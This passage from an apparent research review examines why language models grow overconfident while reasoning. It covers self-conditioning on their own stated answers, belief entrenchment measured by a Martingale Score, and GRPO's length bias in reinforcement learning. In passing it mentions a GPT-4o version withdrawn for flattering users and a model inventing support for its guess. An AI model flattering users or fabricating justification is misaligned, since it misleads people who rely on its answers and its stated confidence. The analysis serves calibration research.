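That reasoner is unusual in being equally sure of every final answer. A calibrated reasoner might instead end at 0.9 on half its questions and 0.6 on the rest. Most of its right answers would come from the first half and most of its wrong ones from the second, so its final confidence would average 0.78 when it is right and 0.66 when it is wrong. If a model's questions vary in difficulty, its confidence curves for right and wrong answers should separate unless its starting confidence already reflects the difference.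 If confidence grows equally on both, reasoning has made the model more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing that the added confidence was excessive requires comparing it with accuracy.

Welch and colleagues report the calibration error of token confidence with and without reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the case for which they drew the curves, the error barely changed with reasoning, from 0.214 to 0.224, while accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4%. Calibration worsened more for another model, InternVL3-9B, whose error on the same questions rose from 0.047 to 0.200 although its accuracy hardly moved (63.7% to 62.6%). On OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B became less accurate with reasoning and its error rose from 0.199 to 0.270.

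Token confidence also became worse at ranking answers. Welch and colleagues score the ranking at 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and at 0 when the order is no better than chance. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the score fell from 0.432 to 0.219 on MathVista and from 0.525 to 0.241 on OK-VQA. This drop alone would not prove a flaw, because the perfect reasoner that ends every question at 0.9 would score 0.

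### Removing the answer from the chain

To test whether the model's own statements of its answer caused the change, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had named its final answer in its reasoning, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. Accuracy could not change, since the answer was fixed. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

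So on these questions, most of the loss comes from the model's earlier mentions of its answer. Masking the answer helped less on MathVista, where it raised the score from 0.115 to 0.200, still far below the 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking pushed the score below zero. A worked calculation can determine the answer without naming it, and deleting tokens at random may destroy the calculation.

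In a smaller experiment, Welch and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason about and answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous reasoning and answers still in view. On 200 MathVista questions, the probability of the answer's tokens rose to nearly 1 after a single round. This is an extreme case of double counting, although some of the increase is plain copying. Once a text contains an answer, repeating that answer is the most predictable continuation, and token confidence measures that predictability.

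Two other readouts in the study, agreement among ten separately sampled answers and the model's self-reported confidence, did not inflate systematically. To measure self-reported confidence, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". During this check, the model could see the question, the image and the answer, but not the original chain. Neither procedure included the step that could have caused double counting, so the pattern fits self-conditioning. The pattern also means that the inflation need not extend to everything a model reports about its answers.

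Across questions, longer chains were associated with lower confidence, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. This seems to conflict with the lock-in model, but models write more on questions they find hard, so the comparison mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty.

The wording of a model's reasoning, as well as its conclusion, may affect the model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the reasoning of several instruction-tuned and reasoning models into short phrases and uses regression to relate the phrases to the models' confidence. Certain phrases were associated with excessive confidence. However, a model may use a phrase more often because it is already confident, so the regression alone can't show whether the phrase or the confidence came first.

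### Early commitment under noisy evidence

Text that a model writes can also affect the evidence it looks for. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions about images the models could not see, so the models had to question a separate, unreliable vision model. For each query, the researchers sampled five replies and passed on one, along with how many of the five agreed with it. They kept only questions that the vision model usually got wrong but that a person working under the same restriction had answered correctly.

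The researchers then replayed 2,000 of these conversations and asked the original model, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3.5-122B, for its probabilities over the answer options at each step. Both models started at 0.25 on each of four options. By the end, the larger model's average probability for the correct option was 0.44 on SeedBench, which covers everyday scenes, and 0.57 on CVQA, which draws on cultural knowledge. The smaller model's rose only to about 0.32, yet its average confidence in the option it chose was higher than the larger model's. It gave 0.93 to its wrong answers and 0.89 to its right ones.

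| On SeedBench questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations above 0.7 confidence after the first reply | 46% | 13% |
| Average steps to reach 0.7, when finally right | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Average steps to reach 0.7, when finally wrong | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Convexity can't justify the small model's confidence near 0.9, because a calibrated reasoner is never that confident in answers that are right less than half the time. Under the same prompting method, the model answered 38% or 43% of SeedBench questions correctly, depending on which vision model it queried, and about 30% of CVQA questions.

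After the first round, the small model also asked the vision model to confirm a guess in 23% of its queries, compared with 15% for the larger model and 13% for people. The answer to a leading question is poor evidence if the vision model tends to say yes either way. In one conversation, the vision model said that a woman's boots were over her jeans and later that her jeans were over her boots. The small model noted the contradiction and then chose the reply with the higher agreement count. A person who got similarly contradictory replies asked what was near each item and correctly worked out that the items lay side by side.

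The prompt told both models to aim for at least 90% confidence before answering, which weakens the case against the small model. A confidence of 0.93 may partly reflect that instruction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the small model's reports follow this threshold more closely than the evidence. The probabilities are also self-reports that the researchers elicited afterwards, and the two models differ in generation and training as well as size. Most importantly for the mechanism, the evidence came from another model. The experiment therefore shows early commitment and poor weighing of evidence, but it doesn't test the special case in which a model counts its own text as evidence.

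A second study, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), uses cleaner logical problems. It gives nine models general rules about invented objects, then adds facts one at a time, some of which overturn an earlier conclusion. Nearly all the models were less accurate after facts that defeated their current answer than after facts that supported it. Several correctly said that a new fact weakened the hypothesis but kept their conclusion. A model that never changed its answer would show the largest possible difference in accuracy, so the test can't distinguish a preference for agreeable evidence from reluctance to revise. Either would help a first guess survive, as the lock-in model assumes.

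### Whether training taught the habit

The experiments on chains share a weakness as evidence for the inference explanation, because developers had already instruction-tuned the models and had trained some of them further for reasoning. Human raters' preference for confident, coherent replies may have taught the models both to write in support of their first guess and to sound sure afterwards. Hiremath and Hiremath partly build this into their theory. They assume that later tokens increasingly support the first guess, and they justify this by citing training for coherent output, which they say reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages.

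Training for reasoning may make the effect larger. Welch and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained variant of the same base model. It answered 80.3% of MathVista questions correctly, but its token confidence ranked the answers almost at random, with a score of 0.011. Its calibration error of 0.189 is about what a model of that accuracy would get by giving every answer a probability close to 1. Its chains also averaged 1,373 tokens, against 168 for the instruction-tuned model, so it had far more of its own text to condition on. The comparison therefore can't separate the direct effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer chains.

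*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, are significantly better calibrated than instruction-tuned models, regardless of the prompt's chat format. It names post-training as the root cause of the overconfidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families on three reasoning benchmarks. Instruction tuning raised confidence without a matching improvement in accuracy.

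*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares a similar pair. Pythia, a family of purely pretrained models, was 30 to 35% confident in its answers, which roughly matched its poor accuracy. Dolly, which consists of Pythia models trained further on instructions, was 40 to 60% confident without a corresponding gain in accuracy. The base models' good calibration is less impressive than it sounds, because they were nearly guessing, with their probabilities spread almost evenly over four options. However, a model labelled "qwen-7b-base" was over 95% confident and only 32.8% accurate. The researchers group it with the instruction-tuned models, but if the label is accurate, severe overconfidence can appear without instruction tuning.

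These comparisons measure how confident a model is, whereas drift is the change in its confidence as it writes. Instruction tuning could raise a model's initial confidence without changing how its own text affects that confidence. There is also reason to expect some of that effect in a base model, because pretraining teaches a model to predict how documents continue. An author who has argued for 17 for three paragraphs will probably conclude that the answer is 17. A high probability for "17" is then a good prediction of the document's next words, even though it is a bad estimate of whether 17 is right.

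Running the same masking experiment on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would separate the two explanations. If the base model's token confidence also rose along the chain and fell back when the researchers hid its earlier answers, the rise could not come from instruction tuning.

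## Whether a model's belief changes can be predicted from its starting belief

A model that counts its own text as evidence should, on average, finish a stretch of reasoning leaning further toward whatever it already believed. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. They look for it with a regression that needs no answer key, so it works even on questions of opinion.

### The Martingale Score

For each yes-or-no question, a researcher records the belief in "yes" before a step of reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, and the change in that belief over the step, $\Delta b$. The researcher then fits a straight line to the results from all the questions:

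$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is whatever the line fails to explain. The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope. If $x_i$ is how far the starting belief on question $i$ lies above the average starting belief, and $y_i$ is how far the change on that question lies above the average change, then

$$M = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

If a model's belief is coherent, its expected change is zero, whether it starts at 0.2 or 0.9. A line fitted to belief change against starting belief should therefore be flat, and the score should be zero.

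Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on 50 questions and at 0.4 on another 50. After a step of reasoning, the first group averages 0.61 and the second 0.39. The two groups started 0.2 apart and their average changes differ by 0.02, so the slope of change against starting belief is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Individual beliefs may have moved either way, since the slope depends only on the group averages. A negative slope would mean that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as if the model gave too little weight to its starting belief.

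A slope of 0.1 is larger than it looks because He and colleagues compute the score per step, so the effect accumulates over steps. If every step had this slope, a belief of 0.6 would reach about 0.66 after five steps and 0.76 after ten.

### Results for six models

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict future events. The opinion questions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the model acted as an area chair at a machine learning conference and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether to accept it.

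The researchers tested each model with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), with one telling it to consider that it might be wrong, and with one telling it to argue only for its existing belief. They called the last the prior-conforming prompt and expected it to produce entrenchment. The model either reasoned alone in a chain of thought or debated a copy of itself.

He and colleagues tested 54 chain-of-thought setups, combining six models, three kinds of question and three prompts. The slope was positive in 51 setups and differed significantly from zero in 48 of those. They report average slopes of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper reviews. The paper-review average matches the individual results only if negative slopes are counted as positive. With the negative signs kept, those slopes average about 0.057.

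All three negative slopes came from the prior-conforming prompt on paper reviews, where entrenchment should have been strong. A ceiling effect is one possible reason. If a model's belief rose to 0.95 both for papers that started at 0.6 and for papers that started at 0.8, the first group would rise by 0.35 and the second by 0.15. The slope would then be −1, even though the model had become far more one-sided.

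With debate, none of the 18 forecasting setups had a significant slope, as one might expect if a model's one-sided text causes the entrenchment. But on paper reviews, all 18 debate slopes were positive, averaging about 0.14.

In forecasting, setups with slopes farther from zero had worse Brier scores. When the slope was near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. At a slope of 0.04, it was worse than 0.25. The link remained when the researchers controlled for the model, the prompt and whether the setup used chain of thought or debate. They found no such link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to use as ground truth.

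Forecasts with Brier scores this close to 0.25 carry little information, so any unjustified move away from 0.5 hurts accuracy. But beliefs moved slightly toward the truth on average, so the reasoning could entrench the starting belief and still improve the forecasts somewhat.

### DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek R1 is the only reasoning model among the six. These are the chain-of-thought slopes with no system prompt, with averages computed from the published results:

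| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.084 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

All five chat models have positive slopes, so entrenchment can occur without a reasoning model's training. R1's slopes are smaller than those of V3, DeepSeek's chat model, on all three kinds of question. The same is true under the prompt that encourages critical thinking, where R1's slopes average 0.041 and V3's average 0.073. If reasoning training were the main source of entrenchment, R1 should have the steepest slopes. Across all setups, R1 was the only model with significantly less entrenchment than the others,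 and its belief changes were more likely to move toward the truth.

This is evidence against the training explanation, but it isn't conclusive. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, but V3 then went through its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is not R1 before reinforcement learning. V3's post-training may have raised its slope, in which case R1's training need not have lowered R1's slope. GPT-4o, a chat model, also has almost the same average slope as R1.

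Some of the difference may also come from measuring the slope per step. A model that divides its reasoning into more steps will show less change in each, even if the total change is the same. Five steps at V3's average slope push a belief about as far from 0.5 as nine steps at R1's. R1 also reasons at length before it writes its visible answer. If the researchers scored only the steps in that answer, most of the drift could have happened before the first measurement.

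He and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to study reasoning models systematically, but they did run a rough test of another change in training. They tested a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, just before OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. With no system prompt, its slopes were 0.016 on forecasting and 0.070 on ChangeMyView, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for the version in the table. The two tests used different prompts, so small differences mean little. Still, entrenchment did not differ greatly between the versions, although users had noticed the change in behaviour.

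### What else can move the slope

The slope can be zero even when beliefs drift. If every belief rises by 0.05, the line is flat and the drift appears only in the intercept $\beta_0$. A positive slope also doesn't show by itself that low beliefs fall. With a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of zero, a belief of 0.2 rises by 0.02 and a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.08. A researcher needs both the slope and the intercept to tell a model that becomes more certain of its existing views from one that drifts toward yes.

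A badly calibrated starting belief can produce a slope even if the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model starts out underconfident, giving 0.6 to statements that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to statements that are true 20% of the time. It then reasons well, and its beliefs average 0.8 and 0.2. The slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2, far above anything in the table, even though the reasoning only corrected the initial underconfidence.

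This can happen because the martingale condition concerns what a reasoner expects according to its own probabilities, whereas the regression measures what happened over a set of real questions. The two agree only if the starting beliefs are calibrated on those questions. With an answer key, a researcher could check calibration by rerunning the regression with the outcome (1 or 0) in place of the final belief. For the timid model, the slope would again be 2, so its belief changes were justified. If statements with a starting belief of 0.6 were true 60% of the time and those with 0.4 were true 40% of the time, the slope would be zero, and any entrenchment would be unjustified.

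In forecasting, more predictable belief changes are linked to worse Brier scores. This counts against the explanation that the model is only correcting an underconfident starting belief, since that should improve the score. The slopes of belief change against starting belief are steepest on ChangeMyView, but it has no answer key, so the explanation can't be ruled out there.

The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of error. Its instructions were to give the probability "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer" and to fill in its own initial belief before the first step. Its readings therefore partly reflect its own opinion of the question as it reads the chain. If GPT-4o is easily persuaded by arguments for what it already believes, its readings will show entrenchment whichever model wrote the chain.

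GPT-4o also received the whole chain at once and filled in all the beliefs together. It was instructed to use only the current and earlier steps, but the conclusion was already in its input. For example, a coherent reasoner might start at 0.5 and end at 0.9 or 0.1 equally often. If knowing the ending shifts GPT-4o's first score to 0.55 in the chains that rise and 0.45 in those that fall, the slope becomes positive without any entrenchment. Other judge models' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, but they would share this error if they saw the same input.

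The score can also miss entrenchment. In the lock-in model of Hiremath and Hiremath, the first guess is a random draw from the answers the model finds plausible. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. It draws A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, then reasons until it is certain of whichever it drew. Its average final belief in A is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6, the same as at the start, so the slope is zero even though the model always ends up certain. If A is right 60% of the time, the model is right only 52% of the time.

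Lock-in therefore produces a positive slope only when the model chooses its leading answer more often than its own probabilities imply. He and colleagues made this likely by running most of the models at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable next token. At that temperature, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 picks the first about 98% of the time. Low temperature can't fully explain the positive slopes, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash has the largest average slope in the table and they ran it at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

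### Noise, and models that receive new data

Random errors in the readings push the slope down, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gives the size of this effect. For a coherent reasoner, the expected slope in a large sample is

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta)+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reading errors and $\mathrm{Var}(\beta)$ is the variance of the true beliefs across questions. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.04, the slope is about −0.04.

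Noise of this kind can't explain the positive slopes, and correcting for it would make them larger. But it could distort comparisons between models. If the judge's readings of R1 had errors of that size and its readings of V3 had none, R1's slope would appear about 0.04 lower, which is roughly the whole difference between the two models' slopes.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows that such noise is substantial when models state their own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case, such as whether a player in a game was the hidden werewolf, then asked for a probability several times after the same reasoning text. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the reasoning texts. The other half was measurement noise, since it appeared even when the text was identical. Averaging several answers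 after the same text would remove much of this noise.

Their results also weaken the case for using a judge. For the most capable models they tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief estimated from all the model's other responses. He and colleagues distrusted stated confidence, but a researcher could repeat their test on a capable model using the average of the model's own stated probabilities.

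The biochemical study corrects for noise by using the reading from one step earlier:

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}$$

The error in the earlier reading $b_{t-1}$ does not affect the readings of the current belief or the next one, so measurement error no longer creates a false link between them. The researchers tested this correction on a simulated perfect Bayesian, adding noise of about the size they found in their judge's readings. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero.

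They then applied the corrected score to five recent models with reasoning switched on: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals for a reaction, and saw the results before the next round. A judge read each chain of thought and estimated the probability the model gave to each ingredient being in the best combination.

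The slopes were negative for every version of the task, so the models overreacted to new data. Beliefs also moved more than the fall in uncertainty could justify, and the first results moved them about three times as much as later ones. An overconfident starting belief would also produce a negative slope, as the evidence corrected it. But the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the chemistry and renamed the options after things like cars and trees, which left the models little prior knowledge to be overconfident about. It also persisted when the researchers inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose.

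These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose models received no new evidence and responded only to their own reasoning. A model could hold too firmly to its belief in that situation and still abandon it too quickly when given new data. The results are evidence against the idea that training for reasoning makes models generally hold on to their first answer. The researchers had no matched models without that training, so they can't show whether it made the models more or less ready to change their beliefs.

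### Drift when a model repeats its answer

A simpler experiment leaves out the reasoning and keeps only the model's earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one list, with each new answer depending on the earlier ones. Before each answer, the researchers computed the model's exact probability for every option, so they did not need a judge.

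A list of the model's own guesses contains no new information about the question, so the average probability of each option over many such lists should stay the same as the lists grow. For Llama-3.1-8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the averages instead shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. A model that only copied its first answer would have kept the averages constant, for the same reason that lock-in onto a random guess gives a slope of zero. The drift must therefore include a shift toward particular options that copying alone would not produce.

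Kim and colleagues interpret the levelling off as the model reaching a coherent belief, and compare the early drift to a warm-up period. But the belief it reached was often worse than the one it started with. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 78.0% of CommonsenseQA questions when it answered once in the usual way, but the distribution of answers in its long lists was right on only 50.0%. The unusual instruction to keep answering may explain some of this loss, but the drift wasn't necessarily harmless just because it stopped.

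The researchers found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to draw a few independent answers from the model beforehand and put them in the prompt. With five answers, accuracy on CommonsenseQA returned to 78.0%. The other was to fine-tune the models so that their early predictions matched their later ones, which reduced the drift on all three question sets. This shows that training can change this kind of drift, but not that earlier training caused it.

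Less drift did not always mean better calibration. Five answers in the prompt gave less drift than one, but they raised Llama's expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.152 to 0.197.

The experiment shows that a model's own output can shift its beliefs without reasoning or training for reasoning, which favours the inference explanation. But instruction tuning could still be responsible, since Kim and colleagues tested no base models. Their main experiments cover lists of bare answers, and they made only a preliminary attempt to extend the method to written solutions. Each step in a chain of thought can add a real argument, so drift that stops after five repeated answers might last much longer there.

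## Training pressure toward longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning could cause drift indirectly, by teaching a model to write longer chains of reasoning. Belief entrenchment accumulates over the steps of a chain, so if training doubled the number of steps and changed nothing else, the model would finish more confident. This explanation requires both that training lengthens chains and that longer chains shift confidence, which researchers have mostly studied in separate experiments.

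### How GRPO weighs long and short answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, by reinforcement learning without a preliminary round of supervised training. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth may come from the GRPO formula. Apart from a safeguard that limits the size of each update, GRPO adjusts the model to increase

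$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,n_i}\right)$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $A_i$ is that response's advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response.

The problem is the division by the response length $n_i$. In a wrong response with an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.002 if the response has 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. So training pushes down the tokens of the short wrong answer ten times harder than those of the long one. For correct answers the sign flips, and training pushes up the tokens of the short one ten times harder.

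Liu and colleagues derive the update that maximises expected reward, which weights every token by the full advantage regardless of response length. Dividing by response length looks fair because it gives every response the same total weight, but it departs from that update.

Suppose a model writes four kinds of response to a question equally often: short and correct, long and correct, long and wrong, and short and wrong. If short responses have 500 tokens and long ones have 5,000, dividing by length gives the four kinds weights of +0.002, +0.0002, −0.0002 and −0.002. Training then mostly moves probability from the short wrong answers to the short correct ones. Wrong answers therefore get longer on average, and correct ones get shorter. The average length of all responses hardly changes at first, because short correct answers gain about as much probability as short wrong answers lose.

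The correction, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Accuracy was similar. Some of the growth therefore does not depend on either division. The rest can't be attributed to the division by length alone, because Dr. GRPO removes both.

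The same flaw was already common outside GRPO. The published formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a response. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked averaged them instead. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so dividing by length makes no difference.

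### Which answers get longer

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tracked the length of correct and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers lengthened only slightly. Most of the growth in average length came from the wrong answers, even though their number kept falling. The example above predicts longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones, but the correct ones did not get shorter.

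Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with two simpler methods. The first raised the probability of correct responses and lowered that of wrong ones, with equal weights, and like GRPO it produced long wrong answers. The second learned only from correct responses, and its answers stayed about the same length whether right or wrong. The researchers conclude that the growth in length comes from spreading the advantage evenly over the tokens and scaling it by length.

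The researchers did not train a version without the division, so their comparison supports only the narrower claim that learning from wrong answers makes those answers longer. The group of wrong answers also changed during training. GRPO reached 71.4% accuracy on Countdown, against 53.6% for the method that learned only from correct responses, so its remaining wrong answers probably came from harder puzzles, on which a model may write more anyway. The same selection effect lowers accuracy among unfinished chains.

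*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence on the division. The researchers trained one copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B only on its wrong responses and another only on its correct ones, then limited both to 8,192 tokens on problems from AIME 2024. The limit lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for the copy trained on wrong responses and 3.8 for the other, which suggests that the first relied more on very long answers. When they repeated the training without the length bias, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. Most of the difference remained, so learning from wrong answers seems to encourage length for some other reason as well. But the differences are small, and lost accuracy under a token limit is only a rough measure of length.

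### When training shortens chains

Training can also make reasoning chains shorter. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) continued training DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model already trained to reason within windows of up to 24,000 tokens. They used ordinary GRPO, rewarded only correct answers, and limited each response to about 4,000 tokens. On five sets of mathematics problems, the average response fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. With further training, accuracy became unstable and began to decline.

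The cause seems to be truncation. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets a reward of 0, however good the reasoning was, so the limit acts as an implicit length penalty. When Wang and colleagues cut the starting model's responses to the new limit, about 29% of the correct ones failed the check. Responses also got shorter outside mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA, average length fell from 4,860 tokens to 1,515 and accuracy from 35.7% to 32.5%.

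The strength of this effect varies. Mu and colleagues trained the same starting model under a similar limit and shortened its responses by only 7.6%. They allowed it up to 32,768 tokens in testing, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 8,000.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found both directions in one model. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with a version that penalises length. These are the average response lengths in tokens:

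| Test set | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13,213 | 11,079 | 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 14,032 | 12,540 | 8,582 |
| AMC 2023 | 6,385 | 7,256 | 3,090 |
| MATH-500 | 3,994 | 5,006 | 1,764 |

Ordinary GRPO shortened responses to the hardest problems and lengthened responses to the easier ones. On MATH-500, responses grew by 25% while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Li and colleagues write the GRPO objective without the division by length. If their code follows that formula, the division can't explain the growth, but the PPO case shows that code and formula may differ.

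Length can also change direction during a single training run. Wang and colleagues write that earlier studies often saw length rise and then fall, though in their own run it fell from the start. Li and colleagues saw a rise and then a fall when they trained a chat model with the length penalty, but under ordinary GRPO the chat model's responses kept getting longer. These two papers therefore give only weak evidence of a rise and fall under ordinary GRPO.

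Whether reinforcement learning lengthens a model's reasoning probably depends a great deal on the model's starting point. Liu and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues trained base models that wrote short answers, and it is fair to say that reinforcement learning lengthened their reasoning. That description fits poorly for the run by Wang and colleagues, who began with a model that often exceeded the length limit.

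### Length in the reward itself

The division by length and the truncation of long responses are side effects of how developers train, but developers also change the reward deliberately, mostly to make responses shorter. Mu and colleagues gave correct answers a bonus for being shorter than the average correct answer in their group, but only on questions the model usually got right. The bonus and a 4,096-token limit together shortened responses by 20.1%, compared with 7.6% for the limit alone, and lowered average accuracy from 62.6% to 60.8%.

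Many penalties simply subtract something from the reward as the response gets longer. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong, but with a subtracted penalty the shortest wrong answer has the highest reward, so the model learns to be wrong quickly. Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the response and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. With their setting of 0.33 for $\alpha$, a correct response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. On AIME 2024, the 7B model reached 60.1% accuracy with this penalty and 57.1% without it.

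A reward can also favour length by accident. Chat training often uses a reward from a second model that imitates human preferences, and such models tend to score longer replies higher. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with ordinary GRPO, its average reply on one chat benchmark doubled, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the penalty, the average was 1,178.

For studying drift, these methods are most useful as experimental tools. A researcher could use a penalty to train two models that differ mainly in how much they write, then compare their confidence. Mu et al. and Li et al. report only length and performance.

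### Confidence at different lengths

The second part of the explanation is how confidence changes when the same model writes more. Lacombe and colleagues tested this directly by varying Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget on the same climate statements. The model's overrating of the climate experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% over the first 384 tokens of thinking budget, while its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a modest budget and then fell.

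The model was not trained between budgets, so the rise in confidence must come from what it does with additional text. However, Google had already trained the model, and that training may have shaped how it responds to its own text. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can rise with length in a fixed model, but not that it would rise in a model without training for reasoning.

Long reasoning isn't necessary for this kind of overconfidence, though, since several models without a thinking phase also overrated the experts' confidence. On a scale from 0 (low confidence) to 3 (very high), GPT-4o overrated it by 0.283 on average, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash at its most accurate thinking budget (0.265). When Gemini 2.5 Flash could search the web, the excess fell to 0.097 and its accuracy rose to 88.3%. The search may simply have found the report containing the label, but the model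 was still missing a fact that longer thinking could not supply.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found the opposite effect on a different kind of task. They asked models to list every solution to a problem, such as all the timetables that satisfy a set of constraints or all the subsets of some numbers that add up to a target. Each model then stated its confidence from 0 to 100, which the researchers compared with its recall, the share of the correct solutions it had found.

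The study compared three models that wrote short chains (Qwen3-8B with its thinking phase switched off, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini) with three that wrote long ones (Qwen3-8B with thinking, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini). The short-chain models were confident but found few of the solutions, and each had an expected calibration error against recall above 0.78. The long-chain models found more solutions and stated lower confidence. The two open models among them were still poorly calibrated, with errors above 0.56, but o4-mini's error was below 0.10.

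This comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning length from that of training, since R1 and V3 went through different post-training. It still counts against a simple version of the training explanation, because the models trained to reason at length were less overconfident. Guan and colleagues also varied reasoning length within single models. They interrupted long chains at several points by inserting the marker that closes the thinking phase, then recorded the answer and the stated confidence. With more rounds of reflection, recall rose and confidence fell.

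### Why longer chains raise confidence on one task and lower it on another

On the listing tasks, more reasoning can both improve the answer and correct the model's confidence, because further work produces evidence about whether the answer is right. Suppose a model must find every set of numbers from 1 to 5 that adds up to 5. It finds {5} and {1, 4} and believes the list is complete. If it keeps working and finds {2, 3}, it learns that it was wrong and has reason to suspect that its next list may be incomplete too. The model can also check each set by adding it up.

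When a model assesses a climate statement, it can write about the strength of the evidence, but it can't derive which label a committee chose. Beyond what it recalls, its reasoning mostly elaborates its first impression, and if it counts that elaboration as evidence, its confidence rises for no good reason. The same problem arises with the factual questions on which gpt-oss-20b invented support for its guess.

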